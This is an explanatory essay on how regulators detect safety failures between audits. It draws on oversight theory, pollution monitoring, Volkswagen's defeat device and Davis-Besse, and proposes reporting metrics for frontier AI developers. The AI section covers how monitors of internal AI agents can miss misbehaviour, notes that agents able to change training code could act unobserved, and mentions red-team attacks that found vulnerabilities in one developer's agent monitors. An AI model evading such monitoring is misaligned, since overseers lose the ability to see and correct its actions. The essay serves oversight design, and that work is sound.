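# How regulators can detect safety failures between audits, with application to frontier AI developers

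## What audits miss between visits

Regulators commonly check on firms by examining them periodically. An inspector walks through a chemical plant, or an accountant goes through a bank's books, and compares the findings with a list of requirements. The result describes the firm at the time of the visit. For the rest of the year, the regulator depends on other sources: readings from the firm's equipment, accident reports required by law, employees who speak up, customers who complain, and sometimes officials who work inside the firm year-round. Regulators of pollution, banking, health care, workplaces and nuclear power have long experience with such sources, some of it bad. The same sources now matter for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have put safety duties on these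 companies, and someone has to check whether they comply.

An audit is a time-limited examination of a firm against stated requirements, held at set intervals or on set occasions. An inspection is an audit that the regulator's own staff carry out on site. Monitoring between audits covers everything else a regulator does to learn of failures. It relies on signals, which are pieces of information that suggest a firm may be failing, such as data readings, reports, tips or complaints. A channel is a standing route by which one kind of signal reaches the regulator, such as a hotline or a reporting form.

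The most useful measure for comparing such arrangements is detection lag, the time from the start of a failure until someone who can act on it finds out. If a junior engineer notices a broken safeguard in March but cannot get it repaired, and the regulator hears of it in September, the lag runs to September.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists worked out the basic choice by studying how the US Congress oversees federal agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two approaches. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, using tools such as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field, and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In fire-alarm oversight, Congress enables citizens and interest groups to monitor the agencies. It gives them access to information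 and standing to challenge an agency in court, helps them act together, and responds when one of them reports a problem.

Audits and inspections count as patrols, while employee tips and customer complaints count as alarms. Later writers widened the term "alarm" to include a firm's reports on itself.

The argument for alarms was largely that they spare the overseer work. As *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes the idea, the overseer learns of bad performance with little or no effort because someone else has already found it. An agency that expects somebody to raise the alarm also has a reason to behave. McCubbins and Schwartz could therefore argue that a Congress that holds few hearings has not necessarily given up control. Patrols take time, and they also reduce the benefit of delegating. Legislators hand work to an agency because the agency specializes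 in it, and they lose much of that benefit if they must master the subject to check the agency. A regulator that tried to repeat every safety test an AI developer runs would have the same problem, because it would need staff and computers on the developer's scale.

A signal that is easy to obtain is of little use, however, if the regulator cannot tell whether to believe it. The people who raise alarms know more than the regulator, which makes their reports valuable but also allows them to mislead. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models this problem. A legislature must accept an agency's proposal or keep the existing policy, without knowing which it would prefer. An informant who does know tells the legislature whether the proposal is better or worse, but can lie. With probability v, a third party then reveals the truth. An informant caught lying incurs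 a penalty t, so the expected penalty for a lie is t × v. Before deciding, the legislature can also spend resources to discover the truth directly, which corresponds to the police patrol.

Lupia and McCubbins derive four conditions that help the legislature learn something from the informant:

- lying carries a penalty;
- someone who knows the facts has taken an action that is visible and costly;
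- the informant probably wants the same outcome as the legislature;
- there is some chance that a third party will verify the message.

Except in a few extreme cases, none of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient on its own for the legislature to learn from the alarm. If all four are absent, the legislature learns nothing from it. Strengthening any one condition never reduces what the legislature can learn.

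*Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) illustrates the reasoning behind the first condition with a numerical example. The agency has proposed either X or Y, and the legislature does not know which. The informant receives $19 if the legislature accepts X, $24 if it accepts Y, and $11 if it rejects the proposal. Lying costs the informant $10. Suppose both proposals are bad for the legislature. A lie that gets X accepted gains the informant $8, which is less than the penalty, while a lie that gets Y accepted gains $13. So if the informant says the proposal is an improvement, the legislature can rule out X. It also learns that the statement is either true or worth more than $10 to the informant, which is often enough to decide whether to look further.

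If it costs $100 to propose a change, anyone who proposes one must value it at $100 or more. By the same logic, a regulator might take an engineer who gives up a well-paid job to report a problem more seriously than an anonymous caller. But the sacrifice shows only that the engineer cares about the outcome, and the engineer could still be mistaken.

Penalties for lying can be small or uncertain, as long as the chance of catching a liar, the chance of punishing a liar once caught, and the size of the punishment are all above zero. Lupia and McCubbins think catching liars is the hard part, and suggest letting informants with opposed interests compete, since each has reason to expose the other. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins found some experimental support for this. They had experts with opposed interests make statements to people acting as jurors, and competition alone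 produced enough truth-telling to improve the jurors' decisions, contrary to what game theory predicted. Adding penalties for lying or a threat of verification improved the decisions further.

The fourth condition probably matters most for a regulator, because the regulator can verify tips itself. If an agency can enter a firm and read its logs within a few days of receiving a tip, tipsters have a reason to be accurate. Without that power, the agency must guess at their motives. The capacity to inspect therefore makes tips more informative, and a regulator that cut its inspectors because tips are cheaper would find the tips harder to use.

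Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on the model, also pointed out an omission. Fire alarms are by definition groups that the decision affects. In regulation these are typically the people who benefit from a rule and the people it burdens, and both usually hold more extreme views than the legislature or the agency. The condition of shared interests will therefore rarely hold in full, which makes the other three conditions more important. Cameron and Gordon describe a related problem that other researchers found in the courts. If a judge dissents too readily, hoping that a higher court will step in, the higher court can start to ignore dissents. How a regulator should handle frequent false alarms is a question of triage.

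Complaints have another bias, which is that people rarely report errors that benefit them. Cameron and Gordon take an example from the economist Canice Prendergast's work on agencies that hand out services. Students complain to the professor when a teaching assistant grades them too low, but never when the grade is too high. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) examines how such lopsided information leads to lopsided political control. Much the same applies to AI, where a user whom a model wrongly refuses may well complain, but a user whom it helps to plan a cyberattack will not report it to the regulator. Alarms cover only failures that hurt someone who knows of the injury and can report it. To detect the others, a regulator needs patrols or data that do not depend on anyone's wish to complain.

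### How long a failure stays open

Suppose a regulator audits a firm every T months, and a failure starts at a random moment between two audits and persists until someone finds it. If every audit finds every open failure, the failure goes undetected for up to T months, and for T/2 months on average. With annual audits, the average is six months.

Auditors miss things, so let d be the probability that a single audit finds an open failure. On average it then takes 1/d audits to find it. The first of them comes after T/2 months on average and each further one adds T, which gives a mean lag of

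T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

With annual audits that each have a 60% chance of catching an existing failure (d = 0.6), the mean lag before detection is 14 months. This is more than double the lag if audits caught every failure, because each miss adds a year.

Temporary failures are even harder for an audit to catch. If a developer switches off a safeguard for a period L, shorter than the interval T between audits, an audit that checks only the firm's current state has a probability of L/T of falling within the lapse. For a two-week lapse and an annual audit, that is 3.8 percent. Quarterly audits would raise it to about 15 percent, at four times the cost.

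Now add channels. Let tips, incident reports, data feeds and the rest turn up open failures at a combined rate r of 0.18 a month, roughly 18 percent of whatever is open, and let them do so independently of the audits. Under a perfect annual audit the mean lag becomes

1/r − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (r²T),

which is about 3.3 months, against 6 without the channels. (Reading the 18 percent as the share that the channels have found by the end of each month gives 3.1.) The same method gives the other combinations.

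| Arrangement | Mean lag if audits find everything | Mean lag if each audit finds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit, no channels | 6.0 months | 14.0 months |
| Quarterly audit, no channels | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Annual audit with channels | 3.3 months | 4.1 months |
| Channels only | 5.6 months | 5.6 months |

The 60 percent and 18 percent figures are illustrations, not measurements, but the pattern does not depend much on their exact values. Channels help most where audits are weak. They shorten the perfect auditor's lag by about three months and the fallible auditor's by about ten. To do as well without channels, the fallible auditor would have to visit every three and a half months. Even fairly poor channels, which miss more than four-fifths of open failures each month, do slightly better alone than a perfect annual audit.

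The gain is smaller for the two-week lapse. Channels working at that rate have about an 8 percent chance of catching it while it lasts, so most such lapses would still go undetected.

These calculations rest on several assumptions, which do not all err in the same direction. The first concerns records. Many audits examine logs, minutes and test results from the whole period since the last visit, so they can find a two-week lapse that ended months ago, provided it left a trace that nobody has altered. This greatly raises the chance of discovery but does little to shorten the lag, since the regulator still learns of the lapse only at the next audit, on average about six months after it began.

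The formula also assumes that each audit has the same chance of finding a failure, even if earlier audits missed it. In practice, an auditor who misses a failure one year is likely to miss it the next year for the same reason, perhaps because the checklist doesn't cover it. Suppose audits always find 60 percent of failures and never find the other 40 percent. Each audit still catches 60 percent of new failures, but the rest stay open until another channel detects them, if one ever does, so the fourteen-month estimate is far too optimistic.

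A single cause can also make several channels fail at once, so adding up their separate contributions makes sense only if one channel has a fair chance of working when another fails. A firm that hides a problem from its own staff, for example, also prevents tips, incident reports and honest answers to a regulator's questions. If one in three failures is invisible to every channel, and the channels work as before on the rest, the mean lag with the fallible annual auditor rises from 4.1 months to 7.4. A regulator choosing its next channel should therefore give more weight to which failures the existing channels all miss than to how many signals the new one would bring in.

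The last assumption is that failures start at random times relative to the audit schedule. A firm that knows the schedule can time them to avoid audits, and there is good evidence from air pollution that people do this.

### Air quality on the days nobody measured

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied air pollution monitoring that followed a public schedule. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air, and monitoring sites across the country measure whether each county meets them. Most of these monitors use filters that someone has to collect and take to a laboratory. By the EPA's 1993 figures, a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and about $21,000 to run every sixth day. The EPA therefore allowed many sites to measure only every sixth day, and at the end of each year it published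 the next year's measuring dates.

Evasion is hard to study because nobody normally has readings from the unmonitored days. Zou used a NASA satellite, which passes over at about 10:30 every morning, to estimate the particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. He compared monitored days with the other five days of each six-day cycle around 1,193 sites in 563 counties, from 2001 to 2013. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so a regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days points to the monitoring schedule as the cause.

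Pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the monitored day. Particulate pollution was on average 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the ordinary difference between weekdays and weekends.

Several checks support Zou's reading of that gap as a response to the monitors. There was no six-day pattern around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that followed the same six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit, where nobody had anything to gain from lower readings. Zou also followed 490 sites after their six-day monitors were retired. The gap at these sites was about 2.1 percent while the monitors ran and closed afterwards, mainly because pollution rose on the former measuring days, with little change on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on measuring days without shifting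 the pollution to other days, and that the unmonitored days were closer to normal air quality.

The gap averaged only 1.6 percent, but the measurements were least representative in the places and months in which the EPA most needed them. The gap was over 7 percent in months after a county's fine-particle level had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic meter, the value of the annual standard, and it vanished where recent levels were far below the standard.

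It is less certain who was doing it. The EPA judges whole counties, and a county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal highway money, so local governments have a motive. They also see the readings every month, which factories usually do not. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings from 2004 to 2013 in which local agencies asked residents to drive less and save energy. The agencies were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a measuring day. That is only about 100 extra warnings in ten years across half the country's population, too few to account for much of the gap, but it shows that officials took the monitoring schedule into account. Large gaps were also more common where wood-products manufacturers clustered. These plants pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so they probably find it easier to cut production for a day.

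Measuring more often seems to help. At sites monitored one day in three, the gap was under 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zou suggests that doubling the frequency may be a practical remedy, though he still detected a response at those sites that were far from any daily monitor.

The EPA's six-day sites took about sixty measurements a year, on otherwise ordinary days, and people still adjusted to them. A firm that expects a single audit on a known date has months to prepare. However, a company that never carried out a required safety test cannot produce one overnight without forging it, whereas a plant can run more slowly for a day. The EPA example therefore applies most directly to what a firm can change at will. In an AI developer, that might include how many people review flagged conversations, or which safeguards are running on models that only employees use.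 A regulator would learn more about these from unannounced visits or continuous data than from a scheduled audit.

Continuous data can also miss failures if the party under scrutiny controls the instrument. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, a follow-up by Mu, Rubin and Zou, examined whether air monitors tended to shut down on days for which local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, recorded a third fewer samples on such days. The paper tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. This is a more severe case of channels failing together, because the readings disappear on the days when they would have counted against the county. Satellite data could expose the six-day pattern because no one on the ground had any influence over the satellite.

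### Which AI developers the laws cover

Four laws now place safety duties on frontier AI developers. All four set their scope mainly by the computing power used to train a model, measured as the number of arithmetic operations.

| Law | Developers covered | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
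| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | In force from January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and offer it in the EU; the European AI Office can exempt models above the line and include models below it | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

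The three American laws cover catastrophic risk, which roughly means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. They name three routes to such harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; serious crimes and cyberattacks that an AI system carries out on its own; and loss of control over a model. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce these risks. In California, a developer that does not follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

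In Europe the details are in a Code of Practice, which companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta did not sign and has to show by other means that it complies. The code adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks. All four regimes also provide for incident reports, with deadlines from hours to weeks, and some protection for employees who report problems.

Outside examination is much more limited. Signatories to the European code are expected to bring in independent evaluators for new frontier models, and at least every six months for their most capable ones, except for models considered similarly safe to earlier ones or safer. These evaluations cover particular models and are not audits of the company. California and New York don't require audits.

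Only Illinois requires independent audits. Each large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards, and have no financial interest in the developer. Its fee may not depend on what it finds. The developer must provide whatever materials the audit reasonably requires, but can insist that the auditors read them on its premises and make no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. Once the developer has the report, it has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public, and to send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney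 general.

The audit checks whether the developer wrote a framework, followed it, and published the required reports, including summaries of its risk assessments. The statute does not require the auditor to test whether a model is safe. For a missing report or a skipped step, d could be high, and because the auditor works from records, it may find a lapse months after it happened. For a dangerous model that went through every prescribed step, d is close to zero. If d were 0.05, annual audits would take more than nineteen years on average to detect the problem.

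## Data feeds and performance indicators

A data feed is a stream of readings a firm sends to its regulator on a fixed schedule. A performance indicator is a single figure the regulator tracks over time, such as a leak rate or the number of overdue repairs. Both are useful between audits because the regulator receives them even if nobody complains. Their value depends on what the regulator measures, who owns the instrument, how often readings are sent, and which readings lead an official to ask questions.

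A regulator can measure the harm itself, such as deaths or tons of pollution. This works for everyday pollution but not for rare disasters, because the count stays at zero until a disaster happens. The regulator can instead measure a precursor, an event or condition that tends to come before the harm, such as a small leak. Precursors are more common than disasters and give earlier warning, provided they do lead to the harm in question. The regulator can also measure whether a safeguard is running, which gives the earliest warning, although a safeguard can run without working. An AI regulator has to rely on precursors and safeguards, because counting the catastrophes that the AI laws are meant to prevent would mean waiting for them to happen.

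Firms usually own the instruments because they sit on the firms' premises. This makes tampering possible, so the regulator needs rules on how firms install and test them. The detection lag depends mostly on the longer of two intervals, the time between readings and the time between reports to the regulator. For example, an instrument may take a reading every hour while the regulator receives the readings every three months.

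Last, the regulator must choose the threshold at which a reading triggers a response. A lower threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. The regulator must also decide whether a bad reading is an offense or only the start of an inquiry, which affects how tempting it is to falsify the reading.

### Smokestacks, refinery fences and stock orders

US power plants have had to measure their smokestack emissions continuously since the 1990s, under a regulation called Part 75. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains that the regulation supports emissions trading. The government caps total sulfur dioxide emissions and divides the cap into one-ton allowances, and a plant must hold an allowance for each ton it emits. A plant doesn't have to pay for emissions it fails to report, so the trading system depends on accurate measurements.

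The plant's owner registers each generating unit, installs monitors and has them certified. The monitors measure the concentration of the pollutant in the stack and the volume of gas flowing through it, which together give the mass emitted each hour. The owner sends these hourly figures to the EPA every quarter. The plant must also periodically hire a testing company to compare its monitors with a reference method. According to the EPA's *Part 75 Policy and Technical Resources*, the agency has a statistical method for finding monitors that may be leaking and reading too low.

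The regulation, eCFR's *Subpart D—Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, requires the plant's owner to supply substitute data whenever a unit burns fuel without a valid reading. The substitute values rise as gaps become longer and more frequent, up to the highest concentration the unit could plausibly emit. A broken monitor therefore costs the plant money, which gives the owner a reason to fix it.

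Refineries present a different problem, because most of their benzene, which causes cancer, escapes from tanks, pipes and wastewater and never passes through a stack. A 2015 EPA rule therefore requires refineries to place air-sampling tubes around their boundaries. EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The refinery collects a sample from every tube every 14 days.
2. It subtracts the lowest reading from the highest, which roughly removes benzene drifting in from elsewhere.
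3. It averages this difference over the last 26 periods, or one year.
4. Within 45 days of the end of each period, it determines whether the average exceeds 9 micrograms per cubic meter.
5. If so, it must start looking for the cause within five days, and finish the search and any initial repairs within 45 days of the determination.
6. If the next reading is still too high, or the repairs will take longer than 45 days, it must send the EPA a plan with a schedule.

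The third system monitors traders. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates US brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA looks for manipulation such as spoofing, in which traders create a false impression of demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Brokers and exchanges report every order in US-listed stocks and options, including each change, cancellation and sale, to a shared database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The records are due by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Software links the records to trace each order across firms and flags suspicious patterns. Analysts then examine the flagged patterns and can demand documents and explanations from the broker.

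| | Smokestack monitors | Refinery boundary monitors | Market surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Harm: tons emitted | Precursor: benzene at the fence, a sign of leaks | Conduct: every order and trade |
| Owner of the instrument | The plant, with outside testing | The refinery, using a prescribed method | Brokers and exchanges, each with its own records |
| Reading and reporting | Hourly, sent quarterly | Every two weeks, sent quarterly | Every event, sent the next trading day |
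| Trigger | More tons than allowances, or suspicious data | Annual average above 9 micrograms | A pattern flagged by software |

Unlike the others, FINRA's system can expose missing reports. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it, so a broker that leaves it out creates a mismatch. The system also depends on a uniform format, since no staff could read billions of records, but software can if every firm fills in the same fields. But the feed contains only what fits in those fields, so it shows that a trader canceled an order but not why.

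### What happened after the benzene readings came in

The EPA set the 9-microgram threshold by modeling the concentrations expected at refinery boundaries if refineries complied with all existing pollution controls. A higher average therefore suggests that something is wrong, and it triggers an investigation but is not itself a violation.

The annual average makes the system slow. Suppose a refinery normally records a difference of 3 micrograms and a leak raises it to 15. The average then takes 15 sampling periods, or 30 weeks, to cross the threshold. With 45 days allowed for the determination and another 45 for the first repairs, the leak can legally last about ten months. A leak that raises the difference to 200 pushes the average over the threshold in one period. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, has objected that annual averages often fail to reveal dangerous short-term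 spikes.

Reporting adds a further delay. EPA's *Fenceline Monitoring Data Collection and Reporting* gives refineries 45 days after the end of each quarter to send in their results, and EPA publishes them after a 30-day review. A sample from the first two weeks of a quarter can therefore take four months to reach the agency and five to reach the public.

Even so, monitoring revealed problems that did not appear in the companies' paperwork. Oil & Gas Watch's *Refineries under-reported benzene emissions by as much as 28 fold* reports that measured benzene levels at three refineries were 7, 27 and 28 times higher than the companies' own emissions estimates implied. Three refineries are not a representative sample, and the group behind the study had sued the EPA to obtain the monitoring rule. But the researchers used modeling software that the EPA uses to assess health risks, and small errors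 in a model are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Benzene pollution has also fallen since monitoring began. Environmental Defense Fund's *Benzene Pollution from Oil Refineries Decreased Nationally in Recent Years* reports a 50 percent drop in average levels across 119 refineries. Environmental Integrity Project's *Cancer-Causing Benzene Pollution from U.S. Refineries Down Significantly* reports that 12 refineries were above the threshold at the end of 2020 and six at the end of 2023. There was no comparison group of unmonitored refineries, so part of the decline may have other causes.

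Refineries with high readings often continued to have them. *The EPA Should Enhance Oversight to Ensure that All Refineries Comply* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2023) examined data from January 2018 to September 2021. Of 118 refineries, 25 exceeded the threshold at least once, and 13 of those recorded high readings in ten or more later periods. Three never brought their annual average back down. Regulators had taken enforcement action against one of the nine refineries with the worst scores.

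By one estimate, a leaking tank at that refinery, in Artesia, New Mexico, released more than eight tons of benzene in the spring of 2019, over three times what the refinery had reported for the whole year. The company took the tank out of service and later put it back. The EPA sent a notice of violation in May 2020. Its *Enforcement Alert* describes the first case the agency concluded under the rule, which ended in the spring of 2025. The alert doesn't name the refinery, but the details match. The monitors detected the problem within months, and enforcement took about five more years.

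State officials told the EPA Office of Inspector General that the rule was hard to enforce, because exceeding the threshold is not a violation and refineries have no deadline for getting back below it. Five of the eight repair plans the inspectors examined lacked completion dates for some of the work. A regulator that wants a threshold to prompt questions rather than fines still needs to set a deadline for the firm to answer.

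### Reported cuts that did not appear in satellite data

China also required its large coal plants to install continuous monitors, and it tightened their sulfur dioxide limits on July 1, 2014. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic meter in most places, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous areas, which the government called key regions. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared what the plants reported with measurements from a NASA satellite.

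They collected hourly readings from 256 plants in four provinces. A satellite cannot isolate one smokestack in an industrial district, so for the comparison they used 35 plants that each made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometers. They then estimated how much the plant and satellite readings changed after the deadline, allowing for seasons, weather and differences among plants.

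| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Fall in plants' own readings | Fall in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | 33% | 21% |
| Key regions | 50 | 51% | None |

(The percentages are log points, which exaggerate large changes. The 51 percent is a drop of about 40 percent in ordinary terms.)

Satellite readings should fall by less than plant readings, because the satellite also picks up sulfur dioxide from other sources. Outside the key regions, satellite readings fell by about two-thirds as much as plant readings. At the same ratio, satellite readings in the key regions should have fallen by about 33 percent. Even allowing for the margin of error, they fell by at most about 19 percent.

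Karplus and colleagues consider misreporting plausible but do not claim to have proved it. Plants may have moved production to boilers without monitors, in which case every reading could be accurate and still understate the plants' total emissions. Nearby factories did not measurably increase their emissions, so they cannot easily explain the gap. Another clue is that plants in the key regions reported much better compliance after stretches of missing data, which lasted 19 days on average, while plants elsewhere showed little change. However, the key-region result comes from only 190 monthly observations at a handful of plants. About half of the readings in the key regions also still exceeded the new limit after the deadline, so many plants were evidently reporting their own violations.

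The discrepancy appeared where compliance was hardest, as did the widest gaps Zou found in American air pollution. A regulator should therefore expect a firm's figures to be least reliable when the firm is under most pressure. Chinese plants also had an incentive to falsify data, because the penalty for doing so had historically been smaller than the penalty for breaking the limit.

### A second measurement

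Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests for years. In 2013, West Virginia University engineers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, put portable analyzers in three diesel cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed tests in the California regulator's own laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

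After the researchers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. The regulator retested the recalled cars and still found high emissions. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected laboratory tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

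The California laboratory's instruments were accurate, and Volkswagen did not own them. But the test followed a published procedure, so the company could design the car specifically to pass it. Testing three cars on ordinary roads revealed more than years of laboratory tests. Owning the instrument is not enough if the firm can predict when and how the regulator will use it.

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the indicators misled the regulator even though they were probably accurate. In March 2002 workers found a cavity in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the reactor. Boric acid in water leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Less than half an inch of stainless-steel lining was holding back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had full-time inspectors at the plant, and the plant scored well on the commission's performance indicators.

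One of those indicators tracked water leaking from the reactor's cooling system. Davis-Besse's license allowed one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, and the plant stayed well below that. But a small leak in the wrong place can do great damage over several years, and no indicator measured the condition of the lid. Rust and boric acid also clogged the filters of the radiation monitors, and workers had to change them far more often than normal. Plant staff treated this as a maintenance problem rather than a warning sign. The operator had also misled the commission about its past inspections of the lid, and later agreed to pay $28 million over the false statements.

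The Chinese plants, Volkswagen and Davis-Besse all support the rule that a firm's figures need a second measurement whose instrument, timing and conditions the firm does not control. The second measurement should also examine something different from the first. At Davis-Besse, a more precise leak meter would have confirmed that the leak was small, but someone looking at the bare metal would have found the hole.

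The second measurement can be rough and infrequent, because its main purpose is to make false reports risky. Suppose admitting a bad reading costs the firm a fine P. If the firm hides it, there is a probability q that the second measurement exposes it, and the firm then pays P plus a penalty F for the false report. Honesty is cheaper when q(P + F) is greater than P, which means that

F > P(1 − q)/q.

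If a lie has a 10 percent chance of being exposed, the penalty for lying must be more than nine times the fine for the bad reading. If the bad reading carries no fine, as under the benzene rule, almost any penalty is enough to deter lying.

California's SB 53 is weak by this measure. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and tracks the laws on them, the law caps fines at $1 million both for breaking a safety framework and for making prohibited statements, including false statements about catastrophic risk. If both fines are at the cap, a company that has broken its framework would expect to pay less by reporting the breach honestly only if the chance of a lie being exposed is above one-half. Reputation and lawsuits also matter to these companies, so their incentive to report honestly is stronger than it would be from the fines alone.

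### What AI developers could report

SB 53 already creates a small data feed by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule arranged with the office. Internal use matters because developers increasingly have their most capable models write code and run experiments inside the company, sometimes well before release.

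Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which information about internal deployments developers should disclose. A developer could probably comply with a few pages of conclusions, which the state could not easily compare with the previous quarter's report or another company's. They propose a list of questions on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Developers could answer several of these with standard figures, filed in the same format each time.

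A short lapse can also begin and end between two quarterly filings, and an average or end-of-quarter value could hide it. The form should therefore ask for the worst value during the quarter and how long it lasted.

The first candidate is a list of internal deployments that shows which models are in use inside the company, since when, on what tasks and with access to which systems. Charnock and colleagues would also ask how long models usually run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. It would be a bad sign if a model had access to sensitive systems before the company had assessed the risks, or if these runs grew longer while the share of reviewed changes fell.

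The easiest way to game the list is through definitions. Much of the literature counts a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Under that definition, a developer could remove a model from the list by releasing it, while still using it to build its successor. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Even under this definition, a company could describe a deployment as a test, or keep an old name for a heavily modified model. The regulator could check the list against the company's records of which models can access which systems.

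Monitoring coverage is the share of AI agents' activity that an automated monitor or a person examines. (Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.) When coverage is low, an agent could misbehave without anyone noticing, which is most serious where agents can change training code or security settings. A company could inflate the figure by leaving experimental systems out of the total or by counting activity as monitored when it is only recorded. The regulator should define the total itself and ask for a separate list of everything not covered.

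Monitors can cover most of a company's activity and still miss many serious problems. If they examine 95 percent of activity and recognize 60 percent of the serious problems in it, the company catches 57 percent overall. An outside tester can estimate the recognition rate by planting cases with known answers. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which no coverage figure would have revealed.

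A count of unresolved alerts shows whether people deal with what the monitors find. Developers could report how many alerts arrived, how many remain open, and how long the oldest serious one has been open. A growing backlog means the company has too few reviewers, too many false alarms, or a problem it hasn't fixed. Regulators should also ask about a sudden improvement, because the easiest ways to shrink the backlog are to close alerts without investigating them, label them less serious, or make the monitors less sensitive.

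The regulator can also check the alert figures for consistency without access to the company. In a steady system, the average number of open alerts equals the average number arriving per week multiplied by the average number of weeks each stays open. This is Little's law, a standard result in the mathematics of queues. If 200 alerts arrive each week and each takes three weeks to resolve, about 600 should be open. A company that reports 50 has either made an error or had an unusual quarter, which it should explain. A company could also falsify its figures so that they agree, so the regulator should read the files for a random sample of closed alerts.

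Overdue safety actions are repairs and improvements that the company promised after an incident, audit or risk assessment and has not finished on time. This may be the most informative of the five figures, because it concerns problems that management already knows about. A long list suggests that the company is putting other work ahead of safety. Companies can keep the list short by setting distant deadlines, by moving deadlines as they approach, or by completing many trivial items while a difficult one waits. To counter this, regulators can require companies to count from the original deadline, report serious items individually, and provide evidence that each completed repair works. Every action also needs a completion date, which the refinery plans lacked.

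The last candidate is computing use, divided among training, internal work and service to customers. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting the share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. A sharp rise in that share could mean AI research is becoming more automated. Heavy computing use that matches no declared project could mean an undeclared training run or deployment. The company could game the figure by choosing a quiet month or moving work between categories, so the form should cover every month and define the categories.

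Computing use is the easiest of the five figures to verify from outside. Cloud companies bill for the machines they rent out, and electric utilities meter the power that data centers consume. A regulator can use these records together to check whether the reported total is roughly right, but not to learn what a model is doing. The other four figures depend on the developer's own records, so only someone with access to the company can verify them.

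Deciding which readings should trigger a question is harder, because no one can model a fully compliant AI developer as the EPA modeled a fully compliant refinery. The regulator can start with the developer's own framework. If the developer has promised there to monitor every agent that can alter training code but reports 98 percent coverage, the regulator should ask for an explanation by a fixed date. This approach rewards vague frameworks, so the regulator should also compare each developer's figures with its past figures and with those of its competitors.

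Public reporting would help outsiders check the figures, but Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing a large shift of computing toward internal research could reveal a developer's business plans and push competitors to speed up their own. They suggest that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. This is reasonable, but much of what is known about refinery benzene comes from outside groups that analyzed the public data. If AI developers' figures stay confidential, the regulator will need enough analysts to do that work itself.

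## Duties to report incidents

A firm files an incident report only after it has noticed a problem and recognized that the law covers it, whereas it sends data feeds on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. But an incident report can describe things that no standard form has a field for, such as how several small faults combined into a large one.

A reporting rule must specify which events firms have to report, and whether these include near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). It must also specify when the deadline starts, who receives the report, what the firm must do afterwards, and whether reporting gives any protection from punishment. Two American systems, one for aviation and one for workplaces, are nearly opposite on these points.

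### Pilots' near misses and workplace injuries

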